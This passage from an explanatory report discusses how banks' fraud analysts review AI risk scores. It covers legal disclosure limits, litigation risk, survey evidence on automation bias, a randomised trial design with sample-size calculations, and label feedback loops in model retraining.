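For decisions under Article 22, the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In a 2025 case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court of Justice held that this means an intelligible account of how the system used the person's data, and that a formula alone is not enough. If the company claims that a full answer would expose a trade secret, a court or regulator must weigh the person's right to the information against the company's interest in secrecy.

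But a thief may receive the same explanation as an honest customer. If a bank explains that it blocked an order because the account was two hours old and the addresses differed, the thief can wait a week and use a matching billing address. Knowing exactly how much each factor contributed to the score, and the cut-offs, would help the thief even more. A bank can reduce this risk by giving the customer a true but general reason and keeping the detailed list for the analyst.

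Money-laundering law can forbid a bank from giving a customer any explanation. An American bank may not tell the people involved in a transaction that it has filed a suspicious activity report about it. In Britain, bank staff can commit a crime by revealing a report if this is likely to harm an investigation. A British bank that asks the authorities for permission to proceed with a payment may have to wait seven working days for an answer, and at least another 31 days if they refuse, while telling the customer very little.

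Both rules can apply to a single payment. Suppose Anna tries to send £4,000 to an investment firm, but the account belongs to Ben, whom the bank has reported as a suspected money mule. The bank should warn Anna that the payment looks like a scam, and may have to give her reasons for the delay. It must not reveal the report to Ben, or to Anna, who might tell him. An analyst can usually keep to facts about the payment, such as the mismatch between the firm's name and the account holder's.

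AI-written case reports make this separation harder to maintain. If a language model drafts the message to Anna from the full case file, it could accidentally mention a previous report. It would be safer to give the model only the facts that the bank may disclose.

### Alerts as evidence against the bank

A bank's records may show the fraud score, the reasons listed for it, when an analyst opened the case and when the money left. In *How AI Fraud Alerts May Raise Banks' Elder Exploitation Risk*, the lawyers Gilfix and Gicqueau argue that documented alerts and review decisions may affect American lawsuits over the financial exploitation of elderly people. They expect this documentation to matter in establishing what a bank knew before it released a suspect payment, and in disputes over which records it has to hand over.

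Suppose an 82-year-old customer sends $40,000 to a new payee. The system raises an alert, an analyst approves the payment after 30 seconds, and the customer loses the money. The family's lawyer would present the alert as proof that the bank knew the payment might be fraudulent.

The bank would reply that an alert is only a suspicion. If 15% of alerts identified actual fraud, as at the online retailer, 85 of every 100 customers blocked because of an alert would have been right to complain. This could be a strong defence where a claim requires actual knowledge. A California appeal court held in 2010 that such knowledge was required for claims that banks had assisted in the financial abuse of an elderly customer. The defence would be weaker if the question were whether the bank had taken reasonable care.

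Explanations could make the record more damaging. If the record shows only a score of 940, what the analyst understood is open to dispute. A list that includes "first payment to this recipient" and "50 times the customer's usual amount" shows which warning signs were on the screen. An AI-written report might describe the payment as a likely scam, and the bank would then have to explain why its analyst disagreed. If some of the report's evidence was invented, the bank would have to explain that too.

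American law keeps suspicious activity reports confidential, and courts also protect documents that would reveal whether a report exists. The underlying facts and ordinary transaction records do not become confidential because a report mentions them. Alerts and analysts' notes can fall between these categories, so whether they are protected is open to dispute.

A detailed record of an analyst's review can help a bank defend itself, so recording less for fear of lawsuits would be shortsighted. The record can show that the analyst called the customer, asked about the payee and had good reasons to accept the answers. It could also help the bank justify rejecting a claim under Regulation E or prove the customer's gross negligence in Britain. A record showing only that someone clicked "approve" is of little use to either side.

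### A human, an effective human, or proof

The rules differ in what they demand, and several of them do not require an analyst at all.

| Rule | A human? | An effective one? | Proof? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes, on request, for automated decisions that rest on contract or consent | Yes, if the bank wants a decision not to count as solely automated | The bank must be able to show that it complies |
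| AI Act, Article 14 | Yes, for high-risk systems from December 2027; most fraud models are exempt | Yes | Yes, but with no agreed test |
| American model-risk guidance | No rule for case review | Only for those who challenge the model | Evidence that the model works, though the guidance is not enforceable |
| Regulation E | An investigation, not necessarily by an analyst | The investigation must be in good faith | Yes, that the customer authorised a disputed transfer |
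| British payment rules | Not to delay a payment | No separate standard | Reasonable grounds for a delay, and proof of gross negligence to refuse a claim on that basis |
| Singapore's phishing framework | Not to hold a payment | No separate standard | Evidence that the bank performed its duties |

None of them requires a bank to prove that its analysts make better decisions with a score or an explanation than without one.

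## Systems in use, and how a bank can test its own

No bank appears to have voluntarily published proof that scores or explanations help its fraud analysts. The public evidence about working banks is mainly surveys of how much firms use AI, a few accounts of single systems, and press reports of managers who worry that reviewers have stopped paying attention. A bank that wants to know whether a score or an explanation helps its own analysts will have to run a trial.

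### What banks have disclosed

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports a survey of 118 firms, conducted with the Financial Conduct Authority. A third of the firms used AI to detect fraud. Of those that used AI for any purpose, 81% had some method of explaining their models and 64% used SHAP. The results do not separate explanations shown to analysts from those that only developers see. Of the firms using AI, 88% also tracked measures such as accuracy and recall to monitor the model, not the analyst who works with it.

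In October, the two regulators published a new edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). By then 86% of responding firms used AI, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). Among the 105 firms that answered detailed questions about AI agents, 80% used them to support decisions and 2% let them act with broad autonomy. At most 9% used agents, or planned to within a year, for any one sensitive task such as initiating payments or approving outcomes for customers. So people probably still sign off most such decisions, but the survey figures don't measure how carefully they do it.

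Many in the industry want to keep a person involved. In Nacha's *How AI is Integrated into Modernized Payment Models* (2026), the payments consultant Jagdeep Sahota would stop short of letting a model decide on its own to move money. In an article by ProSight, a banking association, an interviewee expects banks to have a person verify each case that AI monitoring flags.

Karaosman, Rizvani and Pekaric (2026), in *Security Barriers to Trustworthy AI-Driven Cyber Threat Intelligence in Finance*, asked staff how they treat AI output in work on cyberattack intelligence, not fraud review. They interviewed four people at banks and two at consultancies, and collected 14 survey replies, eight of them from the finance sector. One security officer said that when a model raises alerts staff cannot explain, "people stop paying attention to it". Another participant complained that nobody tells them when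 a tool was last retrained or how its performance is measured.

The survey is too small to show how common these problems are. The paper's abstract also gives 57.1% as the share of respondents who rarely use AI, while its results section gives the same figure for those who use it daily. The results section is more likely to be right because it includes a full breakdown: eight people use AI daily, three weekly, two rarely and one never. Karaosman and colleagues also searched for earlier research and found 12 relevant publications, of which apparently only one described a pilot or a system in operation.

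### Bored reviewers

Other reports describe the opposite problem, staff who accept AI output too readily. In American Banker, *Another potential AI problem* (Crosman, 2026) reports that bank leaders are starting to worry about "glazed-eyed workers" who miss the mistakes of models that are usually right. In October the same publication followed with *Beware the AI sycophant and 'cognitive surrender'* (Campbell, 2026), which covers research suggesting that AI programs reinforce bad decisions.

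Wolters Kluwer, a software and information company, surveyed 230 American banking professionals for its *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026). When asked which human factor most threatened the safe use of AI, 34% chose automation bias, more than chose badly designed incentives, missing skills or unauthorised tools. The company argues that banks encourage this bias when they reward speed and volume regardless of decision quality. That is plausible, but the survey collected opinions, mostly from senior staff, and did not measure how often reviewers accepted wrong outputs.

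None of this reporting is specifically about fraud analysts, and the worry about habitual agreement applies more to some of their work than to the rest. Reviewers get used to agreeing when a system gives clear verdicts and is nearly always right. Scores in the review band don't give a clear verdict, but an alert from a system like OCBC's, where analysts confirm 89% of cases, comes much closer to one.

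AI can also make people much more accurate overall despite automation bias. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes an experiment in which 40 clinicians looked for torn ligaments in knee scans. Their accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4% with AI, and the researchers attributed almost half of the remaining mistakes to automation bias. By that estimate, the bias reduced accuracy by less than 2 points, while the net gain was about 9. A bank therefore needs to measure both the errors a score causes and the errors it prevents.

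### Why before-and-after figures mislead

Banks and vendors usually compare results before and after a new system arrives. *Agents of Change* (2026), by the British trade association techUK, says that AI agents already detect fraud in live contact centres and calls the results of such systems "measurable and material", but its summary gives no figures. OCBC published figures, but they combine the effects of a new model and new explanations.

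Even a bank that changes only one thing can be misled:

- Banks often buy a tool after an unusually bad period, when losses would probably have fallen anyway.
- Fraudsters change their methods, and staff come and go or gain experience.
- Recent fraud is incomplete in the records. Suppose customers suffer 1,000 frauds every month and report 70% of them within a month. A bank that compares the latest month with an older one will see a fall from 1,000 to 700, although nothing has changed.

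A control group allows for all of these. Suppose that losses fall by 20% among analysts who start to see explanations, and by 18% over the same months among comparable analysts who do not. The explanations then probably account for only about 2 percentage points of the first group's drop.

Workload savings are particularly easy to misread because they don't show whether the right alerts were closed. The European bank that automatically closed its lowest-scoring money-laundering alerts cut its investigators' workload by about 20%, but closing a fifth of the alerts at random would have done the same. To find out whether the low-scoring alerts were safe to close, the bank would have to investigate a sample of them.

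### A trial a bank could run

A bank can avoid the main weaknesses of the two experiments at the retailer with the following design:

1. Take alerts at random from the ordinary queue, and so keep the usual base rate.
2. Assign each alert at random to one of three screens: data only, data with the score, or data with the score and an explanation.
3. Give different analysts the screens in different orders.
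4. Let analysts escalate as they normally would.
5. Have someone who knows neither the score nor the screen establish whether each case was fraudulent.
6. Choose the main measure, and the smallest difference that would matter, before looking at any results.

With three screens there are six possible orders, so 18 analysts could form six groups of three. Each analyst might use each screen for a week. Changing the screen from case to case would balance practice better but increase carry-over from one screen to the next. A bank with a large staff could instead keep each analyst on one screen throughout. This avoids carry-over but needs many more analysts, because differences in skill between the groups no longer cancel out.

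The trial could use old or live alerts. Old alerts give quick results, but the analyst cannot phone the customer and has no queue to clear. A trial on live alerts includes customer calls and a real queue, but the bank must wait months for outcomes and pay for follow-up calls about declined payments. The bank could sensibly start with a pilot on old alerts, then run a live trial if nothing alarming emerges.

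The bank would need five measures:

| Measure | What to count |
|---|---|
| Recall | Frauds stopped, including those a senior analyst stopped after escalation |
| False positive rate | Legitimate cases wrongly declined or blocked |
| Money lost | Losses and reimbursements from missed frauds, plus the cost of turning away genuine customers |
| Time | The analyst's own time, plus the recorded time of senior analysts and customer calls |
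| Wrong scores followed | Extra errors on cases where the score pointed the wrong way |

The last one takes some work to measure inside the review band. The bank could select legitimate cases that scored near the top of the band. Suppose analysts decline 12% of these when they see only the data and 20% when they also see the score. Because the bank assigned the screens at random, the extra 8 points are probably due to the misleading scores.

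The bank should then look at frauds with equally high scores, where the score ought to help. Suppose analysts stop 50% of them without the score and 65% with it. If a fifth of the high-scoring cases are fraudulent, showing the score leads to about 6 more wrong declines and 3 more stopped frauds per 100 cases. At the retailer's costs, where a missed fraud is 3.75 times as bad as a wrong decline, the score would still be worth showing. Comparing the two screens that show the score would reveal whether explanations make analysts follow wrong scores more often. The bank can run the same test on frauds near the bottom of the band to see whether low scores falsely reassure analysts.

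### How many cases it takes

The number of frauds needed for each screen is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two recall rates. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no difference, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists.

In the repeat experiment at the retailer, recall was 49% with the score and as low as 38% with a real explanation. To detect a fall from 49% to 39%, a bank needs

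*n* = 7.84 × (0.2499 + 0.2379) / 0.01 ≈ 380 frauds

At a base rate of 15%, that means some 2,550 cases per screen. Rarer fraud or a smaller effect raises the number quickly.

| Fall in recall | Frauds per screen | Cases at 15% fraud | Cases at 5% fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49% to 34% | 170 | 1,100 | 3,300 |
| 49% to 39% | 380 | 2,550 | 7,700 |
| 49% to 44% | 1,560 | 10,400 | 31,200 |

A bank could reach 380 frauds with only about 770 cases per screen if half the cases were fraudulent. But analysts might then behave differently than they do at work, which would make the result harder to apply.

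Three screens with 2,550 cases each come to 7,650 in total. At the retailer's pace, 18 analysts would need about five hours each. If every case took six minutes, as in the simulation of Brazilian instant payments, they would each need more than a working week. In a live trial, they would be doing most of this work anyway.

These numbers are minimums. A bank that makes two main comparisons (score against data only, and explanation against score) should use a stricter significance threshold for each, which raises the requirement to about 460 frauds per screen. The formula also ignores differences between analysts. To apply the result to analysts who did not take part, the bank has to allow for the possibility that explanations help some analysts and harm others.

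Suppose the true effect on recall varies between analysts with a standard deviation of 10 points. To detect an average fall of 10 points with 80% power, the standard error must be at most 3.6 points. With three analysts, variation between them alone gives a standard error of 10 / √3 = 5.8 points, so no number of cases would be enough. With 18 analysts, it contributes 2.4 points, and the trial needs about 680 frauds per screen, or 4,500 cases at 15% fraud. A bank with few analysts can still find out what works for them, but not what would work for new colleagues.

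Measuring the false positive rate takes fewer cases because legitimate payments are much more common. With 2,550 cases per screen, the trial could detect a change of about 3 percentage points from the retailer's 12%, if we ignore differences between analysts.

### Safeguards in daily work

A trial lasts a few weeks, but reviewers may become complacent over years. So a bank can also build checks into the ordinary queue, although none of the checks below has been tested thoroughly on fraud analysts.

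A bank could hide the score until the analyst has recorded a first judgement. The analyst then has to form an opinion from the evidence, and the bank learns how often the score changes that opinion and whether the change is an improvement. This takes up most of the time the score would have saved and adds a second look at each case, so a bank might do it only for large payments. The evidence for this approach is mixed. People predicting which students would drop out improved when they saw an AI's suggestion after making their own choice, but experienced quiz players often stuck to wrong first answers.

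A bank can test whether analysts are still paying attention by planting known cases in the queue. Crosman's article includes advice to plant errors and track who catches them. In fraud review, these would be old cases with settled outcomes, made to look current and kept from triggering a real block. They should include frauds with low scores and legitimate payments with high ones, because an analyst can get cases with accurate scores right just by following the score.

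Suppose 2% of an analyst's 400 daily alerts are planted, and half of the planted alerts are frauds. In 20 working days the analyst judges 80 planted frauds, enough to estimate a recall of 50% to within about 11 percentage points. An analyst who handles only 30 alerts a day would need more than a year to judge as many, so a small team should pool its results rather than rank individuals. The planted share should stay small because extra frauds raise the base rate.

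A bank can also keep a permanent control group by hiding the score on a small random share of alerts. This would warn it if the score stopped being useful. Suppose a team reviews 10,000 alerts a month and hides the score on 5% of them. At the retailer's rates, those 500 alerts would take about four more hours in total, including escalations, and analysts would wrongly decline about 28 more customers. Because the other 95% are such a large comparison group, about 200 frauds with the score hidden would be enough to detect a 10-point difference in recall. The bank would collect them in about three months, and then have to wait for the outcomes.

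Showing the model's past accuracy adds almost no time to the analyst's work. The screen might show that 56 of the last 400 payments with similar scores were fraudulent, or 14%, give or take about 3 points. This would correct an analyst who reads a score of 560 as a 56% chance of fraud. Analysts have asked for such a record, but its effect on their decisions is untested. BrainFacts describes a hiring experiment in which ratings on several factors helped more than a single overall score, while reminding people that they were responsible for the final decision did not help. So a notice that analysts remain accountable is probably not an effective safeguard on its own.

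Feedback on outcomes lets analysts learn when to trust the score. But if the feedback comes only from fraud reports, they hear about the frauds they approved and never about the customers they wrongly declined, and this could make them decline more payments. A bank should therefore also call the customers behind a random sample of declined payments. Planted cases give feedback faster, because the analyst can see the answer immediately. Experiments in other fields have had mixed results on whether feedback also makes explanations more useful.

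The consultancy Deloitte recommends tracking how often staff override the AI. Collecting the data takes almost no effort where a system recommends a decision, but the data are easy to misinterpret. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations a month, and 100 of them are wrong.

| | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 80 | 40 |
| Overrides that were right | 60 (75%) | 32 (80%) |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 40 | 68 |
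| Final decisions that were right | 940 | 924 |

The analysts' overrides were more often right in June, but their decisions overall were worse. A bank that checked only the overrides would conclude that its analysts had improved. To find the 68 wrong recommendations that the analysts accepted, it has to check a random sample of the cases where they agreed with the system. It should also not require a written reason only for overrides, because that makes agreeing the easier choice.

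All these checks concern cases that reach an analyst. The ABA Banking Journal (2025) notes that staff in lending can sample an algorithm's decisions to check its performance, and argues that the same should apply to AI agents. In fraud detection, sampling automatic approvals can uncover a type of fraud that the model does not recognise, months before customers report it. Because such fraud is rare, finding it takes many reviews. If one in 1,000 automatic approvals is fraudulent, a sample of 3,000 will contain about three frauds and take 300 hours to review at six minutes per case. Sampling more heavily just below the review band would find more fraud, but the bank would need to correct for the uneven sampling when estimating the total.

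### When decisions become training data

OCBC later uses its analysts' decisions to help train the model. This makes sense if the decisions are right, but it can entrench the model's mistakes.

Suppose the model wrongly gives high scores to payments from a certain brand of phone. Analysts see the scores and decline more of these payments. No cardholder disputes a declined payment, and the bank records them all as fraud. The next version of the model is trained on these records and gives payments from that brand even higher scores.

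If the bank labels every declined payment as fraud, and customers report every fraud that gets through, then

recorded fraud rate = *f* + (1 − *f*) × false positive rate

where *f* is the true rate. Recall drops out, because the bank records a fraud as fraud whether the analyst stops it or the customer reports it. Say 10% of the payments from these phones are fraudulent, and analysts decline 20% of the legitimate ones. The recorded rate is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.20 = 28%. If the retrained model's higher scores lead analysts to decline 30% of the legitimate payments, the recorded rate rises to 37%. Eventually the scores may pass the cut-off for automatic decline, and then no analyst sees these payments at all.

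The bank's usual monitoring would not reveal the problem. If analysts stop half the frauds, they decline 50 fraudulent and 180 legitimate payments out of 1,000 from these phones. Their true precision is 22%, but by the bank's own labels all 230 declines were correct.

The loop can also run in the other direction. A victim of a romance scam may not report it for years, and in the meantime the bank's records list the payment as legitimate. The model learns to give similar payments low scores, so fewer of them reach an analyst, and the bank has fewer chances to discover its mistake.

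Nobody knows how strong these effects are at any real bank. The simplest precaution is to record "declined" and "confirmed as fraud" as different outcomes, and to train the model only on confirmed outcomes. That leaves gaps, because banks confirm some kinds of fraud much more easily than others. Random audits like those Deng proposes would help fill them. Decisions that analysts made without seeing the score are also useful, because the model cannot have influenced them directly, but they cannot replace confirmed outcomes. Without the score, the retailer's analysts wrongly declined nearly 19% of legitimate payments, and a model trained on those decisions would learn their mistakes.
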